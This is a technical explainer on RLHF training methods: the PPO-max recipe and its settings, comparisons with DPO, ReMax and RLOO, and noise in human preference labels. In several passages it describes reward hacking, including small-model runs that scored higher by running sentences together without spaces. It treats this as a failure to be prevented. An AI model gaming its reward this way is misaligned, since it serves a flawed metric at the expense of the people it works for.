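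DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for DeepSeek-R1, the model it meant people to use, training it first on thousands of example solutions and later on about 800,000 supervised samples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, SFT remains crucial for open-ended questions and creative writing, where reliable rewards are hard to define. Fudan's claim was too broad for reinforcement learning in general, but DeepSeek's practice supports it for RLHF on chat. Neither DeepSeek nor ByteDance reports a direct test, which would train a large base model against a learned reward model without SFT.

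## What exactly is in PPO-max, and how do its parts work together?

PPO-max is a combination of settings for PPO rather than a new algorithm. Zheng and colleagues tested clipping, penalties and initialization, then combined what had worked best for each component of PPO. A single paragraph of Part I lists the recipe's eight measures, with almost no numbers. Only two of them, the copied critic and the loss on pre-training text, were tested by changing them within the full recipe. The main evidence that the combination is stable is one long training run.

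### One training iteration

Before PPO starts, the trainer loads the usual four models, with the critic copied from the reward model, and trains the critic alone until the value loss is close to zero. After that, each iteration goes as follows:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, which gives 128 responses in Part I's setup. The trainer stores them with their token probabilities and the critic's predictions.
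2. The reward model scores each response. The trainer subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation, and cuts off anything beyond ±δ.
3. At every token, the trainer subtracts the KL penalty. The last token also receives the clipped score.
4. GAE turns these rewards and the critic's predictions into advantages.
5. Taking 32 responses at a time, the trainer updates the policy on the usual PPO objective plus a language-modeling term on pre-training text. It limits the size of the gradient before each update.
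6. The trainer updates the critic on the same responses, with a limit on how far each prediction can move.
7. The trainer soon replaces the stored responses with new ones, because the buffer is small.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Because the trainer subtracts the KL penalty after clipping, the penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh any score. In Part II, Wang and colleagues report a reward clip of 0.8 and a KL weight of 0.05. If the clip applies to normalized scores, as in PPO-max, the best response can score at most 1.6 more than the worst. A KL divergence of 32 per response, or 0.16 per token over 200 tokens, cancels that gain. A policy that has drifted further would get a higher total reward by going back to the SFT model, however much the reward model overrates its answers. Without the clip, a nonsense response with a normalized score of 20 could offset a divergence of 400.

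This limit holds however the running mean moves, so it compensates for the weakness in running normalization that a policy can always gain by beating its own recent average.

Normalization is another reason to pre-train the critic, because a critic copied from the reward model starts out predicting raw scores. In the earlier normalization example, a raw score of 3.2 became 2.0, and a clip of 0.8 would cut it to 0.8. If the copied critic predicts 3.2 just before the end marker, the marker gets an advantage of −2.4, even though the response is one of the best. Pre-training can correct the scale before such errors reach the policy if it uses the processed rewards, but Part I doesn't specify whether it does.

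### The published settings

Zheng and colleagues refer readers to their code for the details. The repository, *MOSS-RLHF*, names one PPO script for English (train_ppo_en.sh) and one for Chinese (train_ppo_zh.sh), but its instructions list no training values. The table gives the two papers' values without comparing them with the scripts' defaults, which may differ. "Unpublished" means the paper's text gives no value for the runs in question.

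| Setting | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight η | 0.05 in the comparison of constraints; unpublished for PPO-max | 0.05 in the MetaRM runs; no penalty in the other reward-model comparisons |
| Reward clip δ | Unpublished; the advice is to clip loosely | 0.8 in the MetaRM runs |
| GAE λ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Discount γ | Unpublished | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Critic learning rate | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
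| Batch size for updates | 32 | 32 |
| Learning-rate warmup | First 10% of steps in the experiments; unclear for PPO-max | Unpublished |
| Critic pre-training | Until the value loss nears zero | Unpublished |
| Ratio clip ε | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Value clip | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Gradient limit | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Buffer size | "Small" | Unpublished |
| Weight and source of pre-training text | Unpublished | Unpublished |
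| Length of training | 10,000 steps | 2,000 iterations |

Part I recommends replacing warmup with critic pre-training, but its general setup applies warmup to all experiments, so the role of warmup in PPO-max is unclear. The KL weight in Part II is also unclear. A caption describes the penalty in the MetaRM runs as "dynamic", which conflicts with a fixed weight of 0.05, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how it changes.

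Someone filling the gaps could start from the defaults of an existing library. The documentation of Swift, an open-source training library, lists 0.2 for both the ratio clip and the value clip. Its other PPO defaults match Part II, with a KL weight of 0.05, a λ of 0.95 and a γ of 1. Its instructions also include fine-tuning a base model on examples before RLHF, as Part I does. But the same KL weight can have a different effect, because 0.05 is a much lighter penalty if the raw scores range over ten points than if a clip keeps them within 1.6.

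Part II also gives the sampling settings for PPO: a temperature of 0.8, a repetition penalty of 1.1, a maximum of 512 tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts the policy to the most likely tokens that together make up at least 90% of the probability. These settings can distort the KL estimate if the trainer calculates it from the unrestricted probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.9, the policy always samples the first token, whose log ratio is 0.054. The true KL divergence is 0.017, so the penalty would be about three times as large as it should be.

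### What each part is for

The evidence for the first four measures stands in the sections on normalization, the KL penalty and initialization. The table adds the other four.

| Part | Failure it addresses | Test in Part I |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization and clipping | Extreme scores dominate training | Alone, and combined with advantage clipping |
| KL penalty | The policy drifts toward text that the reward model overrates | Alone, at several weights, and combined with a reference-model ratio |
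| Critic copied from the reward model | The critic starts without useful predictions | Against an SFT copy, within PPO-max |
| Critic pre-training | Bad early advantages mislead the policy | Added to vanilla PPO |
| Gradient clipping | One noisy batch causes a huge update | Alone, with no visible difference |
| Small buffer | The policy learns from outdated responses | Only the opposite extreme, an imitation of an infinite buffer |
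| Value-loss clipping | The critic's predictions jump | Only in combination with changes to rewards or advantages |
| Loss on pre-training text | The policy loses general abilities | As PPO-ptx, on a Chinese exam benchmark |

Removing one part of PPO-max at a time, as ByteDance did with *VAPO*, would be more informative than further tests on vanilla PPO, because several parts have overlapping effects. For example, reward clipping might be unnecessary once the KL penalty is in place, or it might matter only because it limits how much of the penalty for drift a high score can offset.

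### Gradient clipping, the buffer and the critic's limit

The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter. Global gradient clipping treats it as one long vector g and shrinks the whole vector if its length exceeds a limit c:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has length 5, the trainer divides every component by 5, which leaves the direction unchanged. In an appendix to Part I, Zheng and colleagues compared different limits and found little difference between the training curves. They kept gradient clipping in PPO-max anyway, noting that PPO software usually enables it by default.

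The lack of a difference isn't surprising. If a limit shrinks all gradients by about the same factor, Adam largely cancels the change, as it does with reward scaling. The limit helps mainly with rare spikes, and short comparison runs may not contain many of those. It's a sensible precaution because it takes little computation, but nothing in Part I suggests that it prevents pattern collapse.

The experience buffer holds the responses that PPO is learning from. In Part I's setup, one pass through the buffer takes four updates, so the last batch of responses comes from a policy three updates old. With a buffer of 1,024, a pass would take 32 updates, and the last batch would be 31 updates out of date. The advantages would then describe an outdated policy, and more tokens would have reached the limit of PPO's ratio clip. The Fudan group uses this textbook reasoning to argue for a small buffer.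 But when the group imitated an infinite buffer, it did less harm than the textbook predicts, which if anything suggests that buffer size matters less.

Value-loss clipping limits the critic in roughly the way that ratio clipping limits the policy. Part I gives no formula. The usual one compares the current prediction V with the prediction V_old that the trainer stored when the policy wrote the response:

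$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big[(V-\hat{R})^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\ V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v)-\hat{R}\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose V_old is 3.2, the reward that followed was 0.8, and ε_v is 0.2. Once the prediction has fallen below 3.0, the second term is the larger one and no longer depends on V, so the gradient is zero until the next batch. At about 0.2 per batch, the critic would need some 12 batches to get from 3.2 to 0.8. Critic pre-training is therefore more important with value clipping than without it, since a critic that starts with large errors would keep them longer. (This assumes that pre-training itself runs without a tight value clip.)

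PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.ppo* says the purpose of value clipping is to limit the effect of extreme predictions and prevent large updates. It adds that the clip does nothing if the stored predictions came from the current version of the critic. Value clipping can therefore affect only the updates after the first one on a new batch. A small buffer leaves fewer of these updates, so the two techniques are partly redundant.

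### Does the recipe break its own advice?

PPO-max combines reward normalization and clipping with value clipping. However, Part I's appendix advises against mixing such operations, and this combination is not among those that converged there.

The contradiction is probably less serious than it looks. Zheng and colleagues observed a conflict between changes to the advantages and changes to the value loss, but their description of PPO-max includes no operation on the advantages. The combination closest to PPO-max that converged is reward scaling plus value clipping. PPO-max also subtracts the running mean from the rewards and clips the result. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the advantages once the critic has learned to subtract it too.

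Normalization may even make value clipping safer. If PPO only scales the rewards, the critic's targets climb as the policy's scores rise, and a clipped critic may fall behind. With normalization and a clip of 0.8, the final rewards stay between −0.8 and 0.8, so the critic's predictions never have to change much. In the introduction to Part I, the group describes the parts of PPO-max as carefully calibrated to avoid interfering with one another. That may be true, but a test of this exact combination with and without value clipping would support the claim better than the statement alone.

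### Mixing in pre-training text

Part I takes the last component from InstructGPT. RLHF can make a model worse at things that the reward doesn't measure, a cost known as the alignment tax. To reduce it, the trainer adds ordinary pre-training text to the policy's updates and rewards the policy for predicting that text well:

$$J_{\text{PPO-ptx}} = J_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

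Here x is a passage of pre-training text, and λ_ptx (unrelated to the λ in GAE) weights the new term. If the policy's probability for one token of the passage falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the objective drops by 0.69 times λ_ptx. The term doesn't depend on the reward model.

The KL penalty can't fully replace the pre-training term, because the penalty measures drift only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. If none of the 28,000 prompts touches on chemistry, PPO might damage the model's knowledge of chemistry, and the KL estimate would not reflect it. A chemistry passage in the pre-training text would produce a gradient that repairs some of the damage. But the pre-training term also pulls the policy toward continuing documents, the behavior that supervised fine-tuning was meant to replace, so too large a weight could make the model a worse assistant.

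Part I is inconsistent about whether this loss belongs to PPO-max. It includes the loss when defining the recipe, but in its comparison on the C-Eval exam it treats PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models and credits only PPO-ptx with limiting the decline in ability. The PPO-max model in that comparison was apparently trained without the loss. Readers can't tell whether the models that people later rated used it, so a team trying to reproduce those ratings would have to try both versions.

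### The 10,000-step run

Zheng and colleagues present a 10,000-step run as evidence that PPO-max keeps training stable over the long term. "Stable" here means that the training curves didn't show the marked shifts in measurements such as KL divergence, perplexity and response length that accompanied collapse under vanilla PPO. The KL penalty directly limits KL divergence, so a steady KL curve is partly a result of PPO-max's design.

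The run was long relative to the data. Part I doesn't define a step, but if the run used all 28,000 prompts, the policy answered each one about 11 times if a step is one update on 32 responses, or about 46 times if it is a full round of 128. The curves showed no collapse despite this repetition, which is an improvement on the vanilla run. But the group reports no ratings of answers from different points in the run, and it doesn't say which step the models in its human evaluation came from. The answers could have stopped improving after 2,000 steps, or slowly become worse, without changing the curves much.

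The running statistics may be one reason training stays stable. PPO-max normalizes rewards with "historical" records of the mean and variance, and Part I doesn't specify how far back they go. Suppose they cover the whole run, and the average raw score rises steadily from 0.2 to 5.2 with a spread of 1.5 at any given time. By the end, the recorded mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. With a clip of 0.8, every response that scores above about 4.4, or about 71% of them, would get the maximum reward. The KL penalty would then make up much of the remaining difference between responses. The policy would stabilize because it had little left to gain, even if its answers weren't good.

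## How good were the models trained with PPO-max, and has the recipe held up?

In Part I's tests, people preferred the PPO-max models to the SFT models from which they were trained, by a wide margin on harmlessness and a much smaller one on helpfulness. But Zheng and colleagues did not compare them with models trained by vanilla PPO, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the gain came from the recipe. Later studies of whole recipes suggest that a chat model can be trained with fewer settings than PPO-max has, and probably without a critic.

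### Ratings against the SFT models

Zheng and colleagues compared an English and a Chinese model trained with PPO-max, each with its own SFT version. Each model wrote one response to every held-out prompt, and annotators marked the better response in each pair. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time. On English helpfulness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. The rest were ties. The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt, though the text gives no percentages for it.

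Part I doesn't state how many prompts or annotators were used to get these figures. If there were 100 prompts, the 14-point lead on helpfulness would have a standard error of about 8.5 points and could be due to chance. The 57-point lead on harmlessness would be convincing even with 100 prompts.

The published sample answers suggest that the SFT models were easy to beat on harmlessness. When a user asked for a way to scam old people, the English SFT model outlined a fake charity and the PPO-max model refused. In a Chinese example, a user asked whether a man was right to eat a takeout meal that nobody had collected. The SFT model defended him and praised his honesty and sense of justice, while the PPO-max model called his behavior wrong. When a user asked where to buy illegal drugs, both English models declined, and prompts like that probably account for many of the ties.

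Some of the PPO-max models' lead on helpfulness may come from longer answers. When one user asked what a song lyric meant, the PPO-max model's answer was about twice as long as the SFT model's, and its four numbered interpretations mostly repeat the same advice to enjoy the moment. GPT-4 also judged all the comparisons and broadly agreed with the human annotators, but it gave the PPO-max models a larger lead on helpfulness than they did. Part I doesn't adjust either set of ratings for length.

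### Did the models match ChatGPT?

In the introduction to Part I, Zheng and colleagues claim "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", but in the results section they write that their models still lag behind it. The second statement fits their data better. They compared their models with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) only on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the only judge. The English model lost to ChatGPT on 45% of prompts before PPO-max and 24% after. The Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%.

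A model can lose less often without winning more often. If the SFT model explains a scam and ChatGPT refuses, ChatGPT wins, but if the model trained with PPO-max also refuses, the result may be a tie. Helpfulness would have been a harder test, because a refusal is easier to match than a well-informed answer. The group says it wanted to show the benefit of RLHF against a stronger opponent, not to beat ChatGPT.

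The same sentence of the introduction mentions models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The evaluation has no separate results for the larger size.

### The cost on an exam

Zheng and colleagues also gave the Chinese models C-Eval, an exam with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, and mixing pre-training text into the updates partly restored them. Part I shows the scores only in a bar chart, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. The KL penalty didn't prevent the drop, probably because it measures drift only on the policy's own chat responses.

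### The missing comparison with vanilla PPO

Part I shows how vanilla PPO's win rate against the SFT model changes during training, but it has no such curve for PPO-max. A fair test would compare PPO-max with the best vanilla checkpoint, which by the group's own reasoning comes before the collapse. If that checkpoint did as well, PPO-max wouldn't produce better answers, but it would still save a team from having to find the right moment to stop training.

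One experiment suggests that the reward model matters at least as much as the PPO settings. The reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but when Zheng and colleagues started PPO with a 200-step version, the results were unsatisfactory. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

### Similar ingredients, another task

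In 2024, Hugging Face and academic partners published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a sequel to the 2023 post on OpenAI's first RLHF code. They reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, using open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size with four random seeds and used the same learning rate throughout.

Like PPO-max, their recipe uses a KL weight of 0.05, starts the critic as a copy of the reward model, and clips the value loss. It leaves out critic pre-training, reward clipping and the loss on pre-training text. The simpler recipe worked well at the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and PPO beat the SFT model at every summary length.

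Two of the runs with the smallest model failed, though. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Yet both runs earned a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL deduction.

These failures are the best outside argument for combining the KL penalty with a reward clip, as PPO-max does. At a weight of 0.05, a divergence of 85 costs 4.25 points, and the raw score rose enough to pay for it. PPO-max with a clip of 0.8 limits the gain to 1.6 points, so even the divergence of 50, which costs 2.5 points, would have been a loss. (This is only arithmetic, and a real run might go wrong in some other way.)

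The small reward model was probably the underlying problem. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the largest one agreed on 77%. The failures also depended partly on the random seed, since runs with other seeds at the same size and settings did not end this way. Fudan's single 10,000-step run is therefore weak evidence that PPO-max would be stable every time.

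### How many of the settings matter for chat?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, improved PPO in three steps and tested the result on both chat and programming. They started from a version with a KL penalty, value clipping and a batch size of 64. Then they added advantage normalization, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy instead of staying frozen. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it:

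| Version | Chat: score from a reward model not used in training | Introductory programming problems solved within 5 attempts | Contest problems solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

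The chat model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, so this column is close to Fudan's English setup. Baseline PPO gave the chat model about 94% of its total gain. The extra settings mattered far more for the 34-billion-parameter programming model, which was worse than the SFT model after baseline PPO.

This is compatible with Part I's claim that policy constraints come first, because every version had a KL penalty. But Xu and colleagues didn't test PPO without one, and the benefit of a moving reference model suggests that a fixed one can limit a policy on difficult tasks. Their results also go against Fudan's advice to normalize rewards instead of advantages. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) likewise reports much better results from normalizing advantages in each batch than from normalizing scores with a moving average, although the model gradually deteriorated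 late in training.

### Is reinforcement learning needed at all?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses. It trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

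where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β a constant that plays the role of the KL weight. This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log ratios in place of the scores. According to Hugging Face's paper, developers had already used DPO on several well-known open models, including Zephyr 7B and Mixtral.

Xu and colleagues point out a weakness in this loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has rated the third. The KL penalty in PPO rules this policy out.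 A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but responses outside the comparison data can still gain probability in the same way.

On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model won 42% of comparisons with the DPO model and lost 30%. It won 36% and lost 28% against an iterative version of DPO, which generates new responses and labels them with a reward model. The difference was larger in programming. On the contest problems, PPO solved 22.4% with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and zero for plain DPO. The zero probably overstates the difference between the methods, because the DPO model was writing meaningless code, which looks like a training failure.

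Their safety results give context for Fudan's 62% to 5%. On another preference dataset, SafeRLHF, the Llama 2 SFT model gave safe answers 52.1% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, DPO to 95.8% and iterative DPO to 99.9%. All three methods made the model much safer, so a large harmlessness gain over an SFT model is weak evidence for any particular PPO recipe. PPO did better on helpfulness, scoring 1.69 points above the dataset's official model, while both DPO versions scored almost 3 points below it.

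### Does a chat model need a critic?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *ReMax* that when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, the critic and everything needed to train it took up 46% of the graphics memory, compared with 4% for the reward model.

They argue that a critic solves problems that RLHF doesn't have. In a video game, the same move can lead to different situations and playing to the end takes a long time, so a critic's estimate of the final result is valuable. In RLHF, adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and a model of this size can finish a response and get its score within about ten seconds.

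Their method builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm much older than PPO. It raises or lowers the probability of a whole response in proportion to

$$R(x,y) - b$$

where R is the reward and b is a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. In *ReMax*, b is the reward of the response the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token. If a sampled response scores 3.2 and this standard response scores 2.0, the sampled one becomes more likely, with a weight of 1.2. The method needs a second response for each prompt, but Li and colleagues report that it ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO and removed four settings. They found that it matched or beat PPO in quality, and suggest that easier tuning may be the reason.

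They also criticize Part I's reward normalization for fixing the scale in advance. That isn't quite accurate, since PPO-max updates its mean and standard deviation during training. But a related objection holds, because all prompts share the same mean even though rewards differ greatly between prompts. In one small batch, Li and colleagues saw scores from −14.25 to 7.25.

Suppose the rewards have a running mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and on a hard prompt the good answers score −5 and the bad ones −9. These normalize to −1.25 and −2.25, and clipping at ±0.8 turns both into −0.8. PPO-max then gives good and bad answers the same reward, and its critic can't restore the difference. *ReMax* instead subtracts the score of a standard response, so if that score is −7, the good answers get a weight of 2 and the bad ones −2.

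Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared PPO with simpler algorithms on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF, which they call HH. One of the two base models was LLaMA-7B, which Fudan had also used for English. Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

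If four responses score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0.2, the average of the other three, and an advantage of 0.8. The others have advantages of 0, −0.27 and −0.53. GRPO does almost the same, but it includes the response itself in the average and also divides by the standard deviation.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in HH. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping:

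| Method | Uses a critic | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, HH (Pythia 6.9B) | Win rate, HH (LLaMA-7B) | Average tokens, HH (LLaMA-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39 |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
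| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

The methods without a critic did well, but PPO's 17-token answers suggest that something was wrong with the PPO run. Yuan and colleagues later found that PPO can shorten responses when the critic starts as a copy of the reward model and λ is below 1. A sample summary in Hugging Face's paper shows the underlying problem, with the reward model's output around −5 for many early tokens and 0.65 at the end marker. Ahmadian and colleagues don't attribute the short answers to this, but setting λ to 1 and removing the clipping more than doubled the length and raised the win rate by 20 points.

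The judge's instructions for HH may also have increased PPO's deficit, because helpfulness was the only criterion. A short refusal of a dangerous request would often lose on that basis.

This probably explains why the two studies disagree about DPO. Both trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 as a judge. PPO beat DPO in Xu and colleagues' study but fell far behind it in Ahmadian and colleagues' study. Such a large difference between two PPO implementations supports Part I's premise that details matter. It is also a good reason to prefer an algorithm that depends on fewer of them.

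Ahmadian and colleagues partly agree with Fudan on individual settings. They consider the KL penalty crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. Removing PPO's ratio clipping and value clipping did no harm, and the ratio clip affected less than 5% of the loss. Fudan had also found that the clipping range hardly mattered. But Fudan set λ to 0.9, while in the later study reward rose steadily with λ and was highest at 1. The policy starts from a fine-tuned model that puts about 60% of the probability on a single token at most steps, so a lower λ has less randomness to remove.

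That study did not examine reward overoptimization, and it reports each method's win rate at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, so it doesn't show whether RLOO would stay stable as long as PPO-max did. Hou and colleagues, who also used a learned reward model, found training without a critic less stable than PPO.

Hugging Face wrote its own code, and Xu and colleagues built on DeepSpeed-Chat, another open library, so their results apply to the techniques in PPO-max and not to Fudan's released implementation. An outside lab could use the English models that Fudan released to repeat the harmlessness and helpfulness ratings without training anything.

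### What open recipes use in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work has moved from learned reward models to programs that check answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) especially emphasizes these verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 and *DAPO* both train without a critic.

Some recipes for long reasoning still use critics, including ByteDance's *VAPO* and, in 2026, *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Neither adopts PPO-max as a whole.

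For teams that still run PPO against a learned reward model, Lambert notes that settings vary widely between open tools. Some start the critic from the reward model, and others start it from the SFT model with a new output layer. Fudan found these two options about equally good. Most tools now keep the KL weight fixed, whereas early versions adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a target.

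## How much human preference data is wrong, and can reward models find the errors?

PPO trains the policy toward whatever the reward model learned from human comparisons, including mistakes. In Part II, Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs may have the wrong label, based on how often their reward models disagree with the annotator. The labels that the models disagree with most strongly do seem to be mostly wrong, but the evidence for the rest of that quarter is much weaker.

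### The reward models in Part I

For Part I, Zheng and colleagues trained an English reward model on 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, 118,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. The Chinese one trained on 30,000 of the 39,000 pairs that hired annotators had labeled. Besides ranking the two responses, each model also learned to write the preferred one. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this part. Minimizing it would make the preferred response less likely.)

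The Chinese model was more accurate, even though it had less than a fifth of the training data. Zheng and colleagues explain that most Chinese pairs have one clearly better response, while many English pairs are close in quality. Better labels may also have helped, since crowd workers labeled HH-RLHF, but Part I doesn't separate the two causes.

The Chinese reward model favored a partly made-up biography of the gymnast Zou Kai, and the English one made a similar mistake when a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. The annotator preferred a response that asked for more details. The reward model favored one that confidently described kleicha as a porridge with rice and semolina, when it is a pastry, often filled with dates. In both examples the annotator was right and the reward model was wrong, yet Part II treats the same kind of conflict as a sign of a wrong label.

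The 200-step reward model may have matched the final one in accuracy but done worse in PPO because accuracy only counts which response scores higher, while PPO also uses the size of the gap. Wrong labels in the test set can hide progress as well. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the model truly ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

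With a quarter of the labels wrong, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs scores 65% against those labels, one that is right on 90% scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%.

### How often do people agree?

Wang and colleagues cite findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs and that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6%. Guessing would give 50%. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports 62.7% agreement between people who could also rate a pair as equal.

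How often annotators agree seems to depend a lot on the responses they compare. When Fu and colleagues compared responses from a PPO-trained model with reference responses, two annotators agreed on 78% of 200 pairs. Part II's annotators agreed 93% of the time when they compared answers from its trained models with answers from its baselines.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability

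$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 63% corresponds to an error rate of about 24.5%, and agreement of 72.6% to about 16%. The first error rate is close to Part II's figure of a quarter. But the calculation assumes that there is a right answer, and two people with different tastes can disagree just as often without either making a mistake.

### Scoring a label with ten reward models

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B. All of them learned from the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different random order each time. For pair i, model m gives the score gap

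$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_m(x_i, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

The preference strength is the mean of the ten gaps, and the standard deviation shows how much the models differ:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i)^2}$$

Part II prints three examples. The last column converts the mean gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula:

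| User's request | What the annotator did | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that the chosen response is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Rejected a paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Chose between two short questions to the user | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 50.1% |
| The singer Demi Lovato's home address | Preferred a refusal to a supposed address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

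The mean of ten gaps has a standard error of about a third of their standard deviation. For the first pair, the standard error is 0.24, so ten new models would almost certainly produce a negative mean too. For the running pair, it is 0.07, far larger than the mean's magnitude, so the sign could easily change with new models. Many HH-RLHF pairs have means near zero, and for these a negative mean is little reason to distrust the label.

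The models differed most on the pairs with very negative or very positive means. Wang and colleagues suggest that clearly wrong labels affect the models to varying degrees, and that strong preferences may contain simple patterns that some models rely on more than others.

### What the 25% measures

The mean was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means that the ten models' average score contradicted the label. Wang and colleagues find this telling because the models had been trained on those same labels. But 25% is also the combined models' error rate on their own training data, and the models, rather than the labels, may be wrong in some of those cases.

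The 25% figure also depends on how long the models train. Part II's appendix shows training accuracy still rising after the first pass through the data, while validation accuracy stalls or falls. Longer training would therefore lower the figure even if the labels stayed the same.

How many labels are wrong depends on how good the models are. If their mistakes are equally likely on correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs, a 25% rate of disagreement could mean any of the following:

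| Pairs that the models truly rank correctly | Wrong labels in the dataset | Share of the negative pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 84% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% |
| 80% | 8% | 27% |

### Do the negative scores pick out wrong labels?

To test the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set. They sorted the pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group near zero, and 95.6% in the highest.

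This is good evidence that most labels at the very bottom are wrong. But those 500 pairs are about 3% of a validation set of roughly 17,000. If agreement rose evenly from 16.4% to 54.4% across all the negative pairs, about 65% of their labels, or 16% of the dataset, would conflict with GPT-4's. The real figure is probably lower, because so many pairs lie near zero.

GPT-4 also has its own biases, and the reward models may share some of them. In Fu and colleagues' test, each annotator agreed with a newer model, GPT-5-nano, on about 75% of pairs, slightly less often than with the other annotator. This suggests that an AI judge is roughly as useful as a second human annotator, and its label doesn't settle which answer is right.

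In the second test, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two learned almost nothing, with accuracy around 50%. The remaining tenths all helped, but training on the strongest tenth alone did not produce the best model. They found that the loss on this tenth quickly fell to zero as the model learned surface patterns.

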